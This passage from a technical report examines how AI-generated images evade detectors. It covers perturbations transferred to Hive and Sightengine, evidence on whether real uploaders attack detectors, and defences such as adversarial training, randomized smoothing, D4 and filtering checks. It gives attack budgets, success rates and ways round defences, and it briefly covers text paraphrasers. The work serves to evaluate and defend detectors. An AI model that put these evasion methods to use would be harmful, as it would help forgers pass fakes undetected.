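### Attacks on Hive and Sightengine

None of the studies covered here attacked the private classifiers of YouTube, TikTok or Pinterest. The closest substitutes are commercial detection services that accept images from the public. Mavali and colleagues tested Hive, and Eddoubi and colleagues tested Hive and Sightengine. Both groups computed perturbations on public research detectors and tested whether they would transfer to the commercial services.

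Mavali and colleagues used their most effective attack from the main experiments against Hive, with random resizing and all four research detectors as surrogates. They could test only 200 images because of rate limits on Hive's free web page. Half came from the Synthbuster dataset and half from Chameleon, a collection of fakes that people had failed to tell from photographs. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies for fakes and photographs at Hive's suggested threshold of 0.9.

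| Images | Measure | Unaltered | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthbuster | AUC | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.738 |
| Synthbuster | Accuracy | 100% | 82% | 65% |
| Chameleon | AUC | 0.978 | 0.833 | 0.794 |
| Chameleon | Accuracy | 91% | 77% | 75.7% |

Hive's average AUC fell from 0.989 to 0.766 at the larger budget. Hive was far more accurate than the research detectors on unaltered images, and its AUC fell much less under attack than theirs, which the same method had reduced almost to zero on average. Hive's team confirmed the results after the researchers reported them.

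As in the main experiments, the attack altered both photographs and fakes, and on Chameleon most of the loss in accuracy was on photographs. At a noise limit of 8/255, Hive still detected 82% of the altered fakes but wrongly flagged about 31% of the altered photographs. At 4/255, it detected 72% of the fakes. Mavali and colleagues suggest that strong noise on these high-resolution images leads Hive to classify them as synthetic. If so, a forger who increased the noise limit would have made detection more likely.

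The accuracy figures also limit how many extra fakes the attack can have let through. Hive's 91% accuracy on unaltered Chameleon images means that its miss rate and false positive rate added up to 18%, so it may already have been missing as many as 18% of the fakes. The larger perturbation, 8/255, let 18% through, which may be no more than before. The smaller one let 28% through, at least ten percentage points more than before.

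The attack probably helped forgers more on Synthbuster, where Hive had made no mistakes before the attack. At 8/255, its false-positive and miss rates added up to 70%. Mavali and colleagues contrast Synthbuster with Chameleon, where false positives dominated, which suggests that most errors on Synthbuster were misses. If misses made up at least half of the 70%, between 35% and 70% of the altered fakes got through.

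Eddoubi and colleagues ran a smaller test that is easier to interpret because they altered only the fakes. They sent each service 50 photographs and 50 fakes, then the same fakes with perturbations from the RAID benchmark added. They used a threshold of 0.5.

| Service | Photographs correctly passed | Unaltered fakes caught | Altered fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightengine | 50 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
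| Hive | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

Sightengine's average score on the fakes fell from 0.65 to 0.01, which put the altered images far below the threshold. It caught none of the 50 altered images, which is enough to establish a near-total failure. If it could catch more than about 6% of such images, it would miss all 50 less than one time in twenty.

The same group also gives one example, a fake picture that spread on social media in 2023 and affected the stock market before people recognized it as false. Sightengine first rated it fake with 70% confidence. After the researchers added noise computed on only one public detector, Corvi, the service rated it real with 91% confidence.

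Hive's result is much less clear. It caught eight fewer fakes after the attack, and chance could account for part of that difference. It had also missed 20 of the 50 fakes before the attack, although in the other study it caught every unaltered Synthbuster fake at a stricter threshold. Hive's results therefore differed more between the two sets of images than they did before and after the attack. RAID's images might be harder for Hive because they are 256-pixel crops, come from older generators, or have compression matched to that of the photographs. The service could also have changed between the two tests.

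Eddoubi and colleagues call these results preliminary. The two tests show that keeping a commercial detector's parameters secret does not guarantee protection from an attack transferred from another model. The two services reacted very differently to the same altered images, so neither one's failure rate can be assumed to hold for a third system.

### From a commercial service to a platform's own system

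Attacks that fool these services may also fool a platform's own classifier, because it has to separate the same kinds of images and its builders can choose from the same few public vision models. A platform can also buy detection from a company such as Hive, in which case the experiments test nearly the same system the platform uses. But the experiments differ from a real upload in several ways, some of which help the platform and some the attacker.

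Neither group compressed or shrank the altered images before sending them to the services. Such processing would probably have weakened the RAID perturbations more than those of Mavali and colleagues, which random resizing had made more robust. Both tests also used still images, while YouTube and TikTok mainly handle video. The attacks on video detectors described earlier worked well against older research models, but there is no comparable public result for a commercial video service.

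Hive's suggested threshold of 0.9 also makes evasion easier, because a fake's score doesn't have to drop as far to escape detection as it would at 0.5. A platform that labels uploads automatically would probably have to accept the same disadvantage.

A platform can combine the classifier's score with evidence that Hive and Sightengine did not have in these tests. A perturbed image might still contain a SynthID watermark, and a new account that posts hundreds of similar videos looks suspicious whatever the classifier's score. An attacker would have to get past each of these checks separately. The tests measured only the classifier, so they can't show how well a combined system would resist evasion. They do show that the classifier may contribute little when there is no watermark and the account looks ordinary.

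Neither attack used the services' outputs to compute the perturbation, so a forger could prepare images for a private classifier in the same way and would need only a test upload to see whether they pass. YouTube makes that check easy by notifying creators when it adds an automatic label. TikTok's labels have indicated whether they came from its detection models, the creator or its own AI tools.

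## Do people who post AI content attack detectors in practice?

A forger could use public tools to prepare an image against a platform's private classifier, but no documented case of an uploader doing so has turned up. This is consistent with *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which argues that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not made defences against computed perturbations a priority. If people who post AI content also mostly use simple tactics, the attacks in the earlier sections explain little of what gets past detectors today.

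### Evidence from phishing and spam

Apruzzese and colleagues draw their evidence from computer security. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial perturbations. They also got data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 samples, so experts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers have used for decades.

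This sample contains only pages with scores near the detector's threshold. A successful perturbation can push a page's score far past the threshold, as happened in the Sightengine test, and that page would not have been among the 9,000. The data are therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. In its slides, the group raises the question of whether real attackers compute gradients and answers, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

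The argument about how much effort an attack takes is stronger. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. A real system also has more parts than a contest detector. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, and the first ones are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries. The filter's response is delayed and combines several layers, so a spammer learns little from it about any single model.

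*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradient attacks. It cites Apruzzese for this claim, so it adds no independent evidence.

The argument may not fully apply to images. A phishing page has to keep working as a web page after the attacker changes it, whereas a picture can still serve its purpose with noise added, so images are easier to perturb. But most uploaders have less to gain from doing so than phishers do, since the usual penalty for a flagged picture is a label.

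### Why rarity doesn't show robustness

Uploaders rarely compute perturbations to fool detectors, but this may only be because they can easily get fakes past detectors in other ways. If detectors became better at catching ordinary fakes, more uploaders would have a reason to use perturbations.

Attackers can also search systematically without gradients. In response to the "real attackers" argument, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, much as the Square attack does with images.

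Laboratory tests suggest that detectors would perform poorly if more people attacked them. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent detectors on images from an earlier attack, which adjusts the image generator to fool stand-in classifiers and adds no noise. Six were between 49% and 66% accurate, and the seventh, D³, was 82% accurate.

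But the attack does not explain all of that failure. The higher accuracies that Shahjahan and colleagues use for comparison come from other datasets. They also tested D³ on images that the same generator, StyleCLIP, made without the adversarial step, and its accuracy was 81%. Unfamiliar images therefore seem to explain the whole loss for D³. Separating the two causes is harder outside the laboratory, where nobody knows which fakes an attacker has altered.

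### Deepfakes that people flagged in 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024 that people had flagged as possibly AI-made. The material came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free non-profit checking service, and from flagged social media posts. It covers 88 websites and 52 languages. Seven people labelled it by tracing sources, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of generation, and dropped items they could not settle. Users often submitted items they could not judge, so the collection is probably harder to classify than a random sample of uploads.

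The table compares AUCs for three open-source detectors of each kind with those of the best commercial system.

| Material | Open-source, on their original test data | Open-source, on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best commercial system | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.90 | 82% |

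Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Their detailed results match the audio and image figures but show a fall of about 41% for video. The best commercial image detector was almost always right when it flagged an image as fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The commercial audio result is probably too high, because the labellers used commercial detectors to help label some of the audio.

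The paper also concludes that no commercial system matched human forensic analysts, whose accuracy it puts at 90% or more. It did not measure that accuracy directly, but based the figure on a check in which two labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items, and two people can agree and both be wrong. The analysts could also look up where an item came from, which a classifier cannot do. In a later test with 22 video clips, 212 students and 13 AI specialists who had only the clips were right about 55% of the time, no better than calling every clip fake.

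Retraining on 60% of the collection raised the best video detector's AUC on the rest from 0.63 to 0.82, and one audio detector's from 0.43 to 0.91. This suggests that much of the original failure came from distribution shift.

### Tests since then

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes, collected up to September 2025. The best academic detectors had AUCs of 0.75 on images and 0.74 on video. Four commercial tools reached 0.94 to 0.96 on images, but the best commercial tool on video reached only 0.78. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, did best on both, with 0.97 on images and 0.85 on video, though it may have been able to look up reports about the same fakes. Only about 32 items in each set were real, so these figures are rough.

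Hive missed 18.5% of the fake images and 66% of the fake videos. The paper describes the 66% as real videos wrongly flagged, but it must refer to missed fakes, because a model that labeled everything fake scored zero on the same measure.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured how detection changed over time. It used 10,866 AI images from 2023 to 2025 and as many real pictures with misleading captions, all from posts annotated through Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system. The table shows the share of AI images caught by two specialized detectors, RINE and B-Free, and two general-purpose models.

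| Detector | Early 2023 | Late 2025 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% | 47% |
| B-Free | 70.7% | 41.7% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 | 82.2% | 62.2% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% | 25% |

False positive rates changed little over the period, but they were high, at 15 to 31% across the six systems tested.

The newest figures for images come from *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. B-Free, the best of ten specialized visual detectors, caught 36% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 3% of the photographs. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged under 2%.

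All ten visual detectors did worse on Yu and colleagues' test set than they did on average across eight older ones. OmniAID's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on AI images and photographs, was 63%, compared with 96% on an older collection of social media images. That collection took its AI images from accounts that openly share such work. Yu and colleagues instead looked for images that journalists and fact-checkers had exposed, so their set leaves out fakes that nobody has noticed.

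B-Free's false positive rate was 28% on the X images and 3% on Yu's photographs. Some of the X images may have been mislabeled, but probably not enough to explain the difference. People rarely try to make genuine photographs look fake, so the more likely cause is that the two sets contain different kinds of pictures.

Video detectors perform worse. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) report that their company BitMind's system had an AUC of 0.82 on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, slightly above the best commercial result in the original study. But at a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 24% of the fakes.

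Liu, Luan and colleagues (*Reality Perception Gap*, November 2026) found that none of 18 detectors caught more than 15% of the fakes at that rate. They made the fakes with recent generators and simulated repeated reposting, so the test shows how badly detectors can fail when nobody is attacking them. They also measured two causes of failure separately. New generators and subjects lowered one detector's AUC from 0.74 to 0.63 before any compression, and up to five rounds of re-encoding lowered another's from 0.93 to almost 0.5.

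### Documented evasion

The use of humanizers is the clearest case of deliberate evasion, since customers pay to get past detectors. But none of the text studies described earlier measures how many customers humanizers have or how much humanized text reaches platforms.

There is also little data on how often uploaders remove visible marks. Yu and colleagues measured the possible effect of removal by giving detectors only the picture from a post, without the surrounding text and interface. General-purpose models' detection rate fell by 13 percentage points on the affected AI images, and by 45 points on the 12 posts that lost both a sign of AI generation and text about the claim. The rate for specialized visual detectors rose by five points, probably because they no longer had to process the surroundings.

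Chandra and colleagues cite a report by the identity-checking company Sumsub that the number of deepfakes detected in fraud rose fourfold between 2023 and 2024. That number excludes deepfakes that went undetected, so the rise could reflect more fraud, better detection, or both.

Some frauds never pass through a platform's classifier. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) lists news reports of a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer, and of phone calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice. In a case from Yu's collection, someone submitted a photograph with two parked vehicles edited out as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 models tested both flagged the edited photograph and accepted the original, although the forger only had to convince whoever reviewed the evidence.

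People do attack detectors when paid to. BitMind draws on an open competition that rewards participants for producing AI media and for building detectors. Miyachi and Uys released 50,399 images from 78 participants, made specifically to fool current detectors. The participants had permission and a direct financial reward, so their number is weak evidence of how many ordinary uploaders attack detectors.

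### Who has a reason to attack

No study covered here sorts uploaders by motive, so the table is inferred from the cases above and from what each kind of uploader would gain.

| Uploader | Skill and effort | Likeliest reason a detector misses the item |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care about detection | None | Distribution shift, or compression along the way |
| Wants views or payment | Little per post, but many posts | Distribution shift, or a new post in place of one that was caught |
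| Commits fraud | Varies, since one success may pay for a lot of work | A different fake, or a perturbation if a classifier stands in the way |
| Runs an influence campaign | Potentially high, with staff and many accounts | Repeated uploads, or a perturbation for one important item |

Someone who wants views may also evade detectors by accident. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports that videos that mislead people are also difficult for detectors. A person who makes ten versions and posts the most convincing may therefore be choosing one that is harder to detect. On X, AI images were about 1.6 times as common among the most viral annotated image posts as among all annotated image posts, so there is an audience for convincing fakes.

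Fraudsters and influence campaigns have the best reasons to use a perturbation, but they also have easier options. The fake Haifa video described earlier needed no perturbation. A campaign can also mislead people without using AI. Chrysidis and colleagues classified 60% of the image posts they collected as real pictures with misleading captions, which an AI-content classifier would be correct to pass, and 16% as AI-generated.

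### How much is distribution shift and how much is attack

Distribution shift and ordinary processing probably account for nearly all the failures in these tests. If B-Free's decline on X came entirely from attacks that always succeed, an additional 41% of AI images would have had to carry one by late 2025, compared with early 2023. For RINE, the figure is 47%. Many of those images would also have had to fool general-purpose models. It is hard to believe that so many people were doing this unnoticed, and generators are known to have changed a great deal in those years.

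A small number of attacks would not show up in the same data. If 2% of the AI images in late 2025 had carried a perturbation that always fooled B-Free, its detection rate would have fallen from 41.7% to 40.9%. Chrysidis and colleagues checked a sample of their AI-image labels by hand and found that 9% were wrong, so nobody could see a change that small. But that 2% could include some of the most harmful fakes, because the people who post those have the most to gain from an attack.

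Other patterns in the data don't settle the matter either. The stable false positive rate on X fits both explanations, since new generators and attackers both change the fakes but not the real photographs. The gains from retraining are evidence against attacks that adapt to each new detector, but not against simpler evasion, which retraining can also counter. About 87% of the images in Lin's political collection were at 480p or 720p, but a platform, an earlier sharer or a forger could have shrunk them.

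A platform could look for evidence of attacks in its own files by adding slight compression or noise to the original uploads of fakes it missed, then scoring them again. A sharp rise in a file's score would suggest a fragile perturbation, although the test would miss perturbations built to survive processing. Apruzzese and colleagues call for more forensic research on adversarial examples. None of the in-the-wild tests described here reports checking its missed fakes for perturbations.

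## Can detectors be made hard to evade?

Defenders can make detectors harder to evade, but the known methods reduce accuracy, require more computing power, or both. Few have been tested against a serious adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the perturbation to beat it. In 2020, Carlini and Farid noted that almost all the defences proposed for ordinary image classifiers had failed, leaving accuracy at 0% even against small changes. They considered adversarial training and randomized smoothing the most effective defences.

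### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the smallest average error on unaltered images. Adversarial training looks for the smallest error on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the budget:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here y is the correct label, and the loss L grows as the detector's score moves away from it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so training approximates it by running a few steps of PGD against the current detector. It then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the attacked images, and repeats. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

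Adversarial training stops a network from relying on fragile features, but a detector of good fakes may have little else to use. In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried several forms of adversarial training on six detector designs. Accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, on both unaltered and attacked images. Training did not fail this way when they taught a network to tell dogs from cats. For AI detection, the network's features ended up containing almost no information about whether an image was real.

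The collapse didn't occur when Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2024), in *D4*, adversarially trained a detector on a narrower task, pictures of bedrooms from a single generator. That detector ranked unaltered images almost perfectly, but the most successful of six attacks still fooled it 93% of the time.

Another option is to start from a vision model that someone else has already hardened. Mavali and colleagues replaced CLIP in the Ojha detector with RobustCLIP, which was trained to give an attacked image nearly the same features as the original. They then retrained only the final layer, which takes little compute. They tested two versions of RobustCLIP, one hardened against changes of 2/255 and the other against 4/255.

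The table shows results for their strongest attack, which used several surrogates and random resizing at 8/255. "Processed" means the attacked images were also shrunk and compressed at the medium level described earlier. The last three columns give the share of fakes caught at a 5% false positive rate.

| Vision model | AUC, no attack | AUC, attacked | AUC, attacked and processed | Caught, no attack | Caught, attacked | Caught, attacked and processed |
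|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.914 | 0.001 | 0.060 | 65.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RobustCLIP, 2/255 | 0.883 | 0.605 | 0.757 | 62.4% | 16.9% | 38.7% |
| RobustCLIP, 4/255 | 0.844 | 0.722 | 0.772 | 54.4% | 29.7% | 35.9% |

The paper's text gives slightly higher AUCs for the two hardened versions under attack, 0.689 and 0.757. By either set of figures, hardening helps a lot, but the better version still misses 70% of attacked fakes, even at a false positive rate too high for automatic action. The 70% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the attack altered the photographs as well as the fakes.

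Processing helped the hardened detectors because it weakened the perturbation and they could still classify the processed images. After processing, the 2/255 version did about as well under attack as the 4/255 version, and it lost less accuracy when there was no attack. A platform that scores compressed copies might therefore prefer the milder hardening.

Mavali and colleagues present this as a preliminary test and describe no attack designed for the hardened detectors, and their results suggest they didn't run one. A transferred attack left the 2/255 version with an AUC of 0.605. PGD that followed this detector's own gradient should have done at least as much damage, but plain PGD left the AUC at 0.723. RobustCLIP is also public, so an attacker could use it as a surrogate. Musso and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed how much it helps an attacker to share the target's vision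 model.

### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the answer that the classifier gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection this gives. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a two-way classifier gives its usual answer with probability p, no perturbation can change the vote as long as

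‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. This guarantee is called a certificate.

Suppose that σ is 0.5, half the range from black to white, and p is 0.99. The certificate then covers changes with an overall size of up to 1.16. These are the sizes of some attacks on an image of 224 × 224 pixels:

| Change | Overall size ‖δ‖₂ | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
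| Lowest bit of 11% of the pixels | 0.50 | Yes |
| Lowest bit of every pixel | 1.52 | No |
| Every value by 8/255 | 12.2 | No |

The change in the top row was enough to get nearly every fake past the Wang detector in 2020. An attack outside the certified range may still fail, but there is no guarantee that it will. Certifying the change in the bottom row at the same p would require a σ of 5.2, more than five times the full range of pixel values, and that much noise would hide the picture.

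Even moderate noise is a problem for a detector that relies on faint traces. Carlini and Farid suggested testing smoothing on detectors of synthetic images. The closest evidence is from Saberi and colleagues, whose face-swap detectors had lower AUC the more noise they tolerated.

The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a fake that the detector misses without any attack can still get one. The basic version doesn't cover cropping or resizing, which can be large changes when measured pixel by pixel, although researchers have extended the method to some geometric changes. The method is also slow. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), certifying one item typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies. At a thousandth of a second each, 100,000 copies take 100 seconds.

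### Giving each detector different evidence

Running several detectors together helps a platform little if they all rely on the same fragile features. Hooda and colleagues designed D4 to prevent this by giving each detector only some of the image's frequencies and setting the others to zero. The detectors can still work because the evidence is spread widely across the spectrum. A network given a random 6% of the frequencies could still detect fakes reasonably well, but one given 6% of the pixels could not.

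To divide the frequencies fairly, the researchers ranked them by how much a typical attack exploits each one and assigned them in turn to four networks. They then trained each network adversarially.

Suppose the system flags an image if any of the four networks does, and fooling one network takes a change of size s. Changing one network's frequencies doesn't affect the others, so the attacker needs four separate changes. Because these are at right angles to one another, their combined size is √4 × s, twice the size needed for one network. In a related result, Hooda and colleagues prove that with n similar networks, the number of independent directions in which a change of a given overall size can succeed falls by a factor of n.

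The system was tested on bedroom pictures against six attacks that query the detector, with up to 50,000 queries allowed per image. Average precision measures ranking quality, and a perfect score is 100%.

| Detector | Average precision, no attack | Success rate of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Three different networks | 100% | 100% |
| Three different networks, adversarially trained | 100% | 97% |
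| One network with all frequencies, adversarially trained | 98% | 93% |
| D4, four networks with separate frequencies | 93% | 28% |

D4 takes 0.7 seconds per image, compared with 0.6 for a single network. Its main weakness is lower accuracy on unfamiliar fakes. On images from three older generators absent from its training data, its average precision was 59 to 67%, compared with 95 to 100% for the Wang detector. Combining the two, so that an image was flagged if either detector flagged it, raised average precision to 80 to 100%, but the attack then succeeded 54 to 67% of the time.

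The design's robustness also depends on which networks it combines. The best attack succeeded 33% of the time against a version with three identical networks, but 99% of the time against one with three different architectures. The researchers suggest this is because a ranking of frequencies made for one architecture doesn't suit another.

Hooda and colleagues left white-box attacks to future work. They tried removing peaks from the frequency spectrum, which barely affected D4, but that attack targets frequency-based detectors in general. The main results concern an attacker with 50,000 queries, and a platform can also stop such an attacker by limiting queries. These results don't show how D4 would handle a perturbation transferred from surrogate models, which requires no queries. An attacker who knew D4's design could train surrogates that divide the frequencies in a similar way.

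### Filtering the image

Compression sometimes removes a perturbation, so a defender can also filter images on purpose. In diffusion purification, the defender adds noise to an image and has a diffusion model remove it, hoping to remove the perturbation too. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested this on detectors that measure how well a generator can reconstruct an image. A white-box attack at 8/255 reduced these detectors' accuracy to almost zero, and neither purification nor adversarial training helped much. Jiang and colleagues argue that the differences such detectors measure are too faint to survive a perturbation.

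Diffusion purification may work poorly for AI detection because it passes every photograph through a generator. In the DINOv3 experiments described earlier, photographs scored as more likely to be fake after a diffusion model had regenerated them.

A defender can compare an image's scores before and after filtering, rather than rely on the filtered score alone. If a perturbation is fragile, even a light filter should change an attacked image's score sharply, but an ordinary image's only slightly. Kim and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3 × 3 square around it. In a pilot with a simple classifier on top of CLIP, the filter moved the raw score by an average of 31 for attacked images and 0.85 for real ones.

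In the larger tests, only one of six detectors, EFFORT, worked well across all kinds of image. It separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.98 for the team's own attack and 0.81 to 0.89 for three other sets. JPEG compression at quality 80 reduced these figures to between 0.58 and 0.79, and compression at quality 70 or below left no usable signal. The medium processing in Mavali's study used even stronger compression, at quality 50. A platform would therefore have to run this check on the original upload, and the check would still fail if the forger had compressed the file before uploading it.

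Two of the team's earlier attempts show that small tests can be misleading. One compared an image's internal features with those of typical images. It had an AUC of 1.000 on 100 images of each kind, but at full scale it detected none of the team's own 1,002 attacked images. The other combined eight detectors' responses to cropping and had an AUC of 0.98, but it misclassified compressed images as attacked. On the competition's test images, its estimated false positive rate ranged from 7% for lightly compressed files to 87% for heavily compressed ones.

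Kim and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack on the median-filter method, and they acknowledge that a perturbation computed against EFFORT might evade both the detector and the check. Attackers already average over transformations so that their perturbations survive compression, and this also makes a detector's score more stable under filtering. But the median filter still exposed the team's own images, whose perturbations were computed with simulated compression and resizing, so an attacker would probably have to include the defender's actual filter in the calculation.

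Zhang and colleagues considered an adaptive attack when they designed their own defence, TRIM. It first checks how certain the detector is, because white-box attacks tend to produce unusually certain answers and query attacks unusually uncertain ones. An attacker who knows this can keep the certainty within the normal range, so TRIM also compares the detector's output before and after random blurring, cropping and flipping. If either check suggests an attack, TRIM reverses the detector's answer. They report that it beat the best earlier defence by 34% on one dataset and 29% on another, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

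Reversing the answer creates a new risk because the certainty check applies to both "real" and "fake" answers. An attacker might make the detector extremely certain that a fake image is fake, so that TRIM changes the answer to "real". Sending suspicious images to a moderator instead would avoid this risk but take up the moderator's time.

### Using evidence that attackers have ignored

In June 2026, Shahjahan and colleagues looked for evidence that survives the attack they had used to test detectors, which adjusts the image generator itself. They argue that the attack changes the mean and variance of an image's frequency coefficients but not the kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are. The spikes that generators leave in the frequency spectrum affect the kurtosis.

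They added such statistics to six detectors. The best, D³, also got extra components that reduce its reliance on what the picture shows, and its accuracy under attack rose from 81.9% to 97.15%. The modified version had an advantage because it was trained partly on unattacked images from StyleCLIP, the system behind the attack, while the original D³ used its published parameters. But the statistics seem to matter. Accuracy was 85% with the mean alone, 79% after adding variance, 80% after adding skewness, and 97% after adding kurtosis.

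The benefit varied widely among the other detectors. Under the strongest version of the attack, one lost 10% of its detection rate instead of 88%, while another lost 59% instead of 73%. On RAID's noise-based perturbations, the modified D³ had an average precision of 0.873, up only slightly from 0.857. Training it took more than two weeks on a high-end processor.

Shahjahan and colleagues then tried a preliminary adaptive attack on one of the improved detectors. They made the fakes match the kurtosis of real photographs as well, and the detection rate fell by about 30%. The earlier attack had not adjusted kurtosis because no detector was checking it, but attackers have a reason to change it once a detector does.

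### Why old attacks are a poor test

Researchers have tested most of these defences only against attacks designed for other detectors. A defence changes the detector's decision boundary or adds a check, so a perturbation computed before the defence was added isn't designed to evade the new detector. If that perturbation fails, another within the same size limit might still work.

A defence can also make PGD fail without removing the weakness. If the defence rounds values or makes random choices, the gradient may no longer show which changes to an image would fool the detector, even though small changes still can. Attackers can often get around this by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation, as they do for JPEG, or by averaging over the random choices.

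In general image classification, one defence used a training rule called reverse cross-entropy to make attacked images easier to detect. *Learning to Disentangle Robust and Vulnerable Features for Adversarial Detection* (2019) reports that the defence's published robustness test contained programming errors. Once these were corrected, an adaptive white-box attack got past the defence, and one of the defence's authors confirmed the result.

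A defence that survives an adaptive test may still fail against a more skilful attacker. The main attraction of randomized smoothing is that its certificate holds against every perturbation within its radius, though that radius is small.

### Training text detectors against a paraphraser

Adversarial training for text needs another source of evasive examples, because text has no pixel budget to search within. In 2023, Xiaomeng Hu and colleagues introduced RADAR, which trains a detector and a paraphraser together. The paraphraser rewrites AI text and is rewarded when the detector classifies the result as human-written. The detector trains on human texts, AI texts and the latest rewrites. This is the same min-max problem as for images, except that the inner maximum covers only the rewrites that one paraphraser has learned to produce.

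RADAR became less sensitive to rewording, but in Perrone and Romano's tests it still caught fewer reworded texts than FastDetectGPT did. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, RADAR's detection rate was already low, and it fell further with guided paraphrasing, which RADAR had not been trained against.

Later work has trained detectors against a wider range of attacks. GPTZero's makers, for example, train it on the output of many rewriting tools and on white-box attacks against it, the closest text equivalent of PGD in adversarial training. Attackers can likewise train against detectors. StealthRL, the paraphraser mentioned earlier, trains against detectors that stay fixed, as any detector does after its release.

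### Making attacks slower and less certain

A platform can also protect a detector without changing how it works, by hiding or distorting its scores so that a gradient is harder to estimate. But Hooda and colleagues point out that distorting scores does nothing against attacks that need only the detector's final answer, such as HopSkipJump.

Limiting queries is more effective. In Hooda's tests, the best attack typically needed up to 20,000 queries per image to fool detectors other than D4 more than 80% of the time. With the limit described earlier of 100 queries a day per account, an attacker would need 100 accounts to make 20,000 queries in two days. Some defences look for series of nearly identical queries, but Hooda and colleagues report that researchers have found ways around those too.

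None of this stops a perturbation that the attacker computed on surrogates. Switching to a different detector can, if it differs enough from them. Kim and colleagues computed their perturbations against 12 detectors and then tried the images on others:

| Detectors not used to compute the attack | Share of fakes that passed |
|---|---|
| Five groups of public detectors | 89–100% |
| The contest organizers' detectors | 90% |
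| Other contestants' detectors | 58% |

Some of these fakes might have passed without any perturbation. The researchers did not know the other contestants' designs, but they think the organizers' detectors probably resembled the ones they had attacked. Switching from one popular public detector to another may therefore achieve little. A platform also has to choose a new threshold and recheck the false positive rate after each switch.

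### Who moves first

Carlini and Farid ask whether the defender or the forger has to commit first. Usually the defender does, by releasing a detector that the forger then searches for a weakness. The defender has to stop every attack, because the forger needs only one that works. Adversarial training accounts for this order by choosing the detector that does best after the attacker has responded.

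If the forger has to commit first, the defender can choose a detector for the attacks that have already happened. In general,

max over attacks of (min over detectors of error) ≤ min over detectors of (max over attacks of error)

so the defender does at least as well by moving second. The difference can be large. The lowest-bit attack of 2020, for example, left ample evidence in the images, so a defender who collected them could train a detector to find it.

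When a platform rescans old posts with a newer detector, it moves after the forger. Carlini and Farid expect the forger to have the advantage for the first hours or days, and the defender to have it over months or years. The early period matters most on social media because a post gets much of its attention within minutes or hours. For example, by the time Meta's policy team examined the fake Haifa video, they thought it was too late for a label.

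Rescanning is more useful when content still has consequences after people stop paying attention to it. It can correct a news archive, expose a network of fake accounts, or support a penalty against someone who repeatedly posts undeclared AI content. The platform should keep the original files for rescanning, not just compressed copies. It also has to limit false positives, since every scan is another chance to flag a genuine photograph. If five detectors each wrongly flag 1% of genuine photographs and their errors are independent, together they will flag 4.9% at least once.

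## What do the error rates mean at platform scale?

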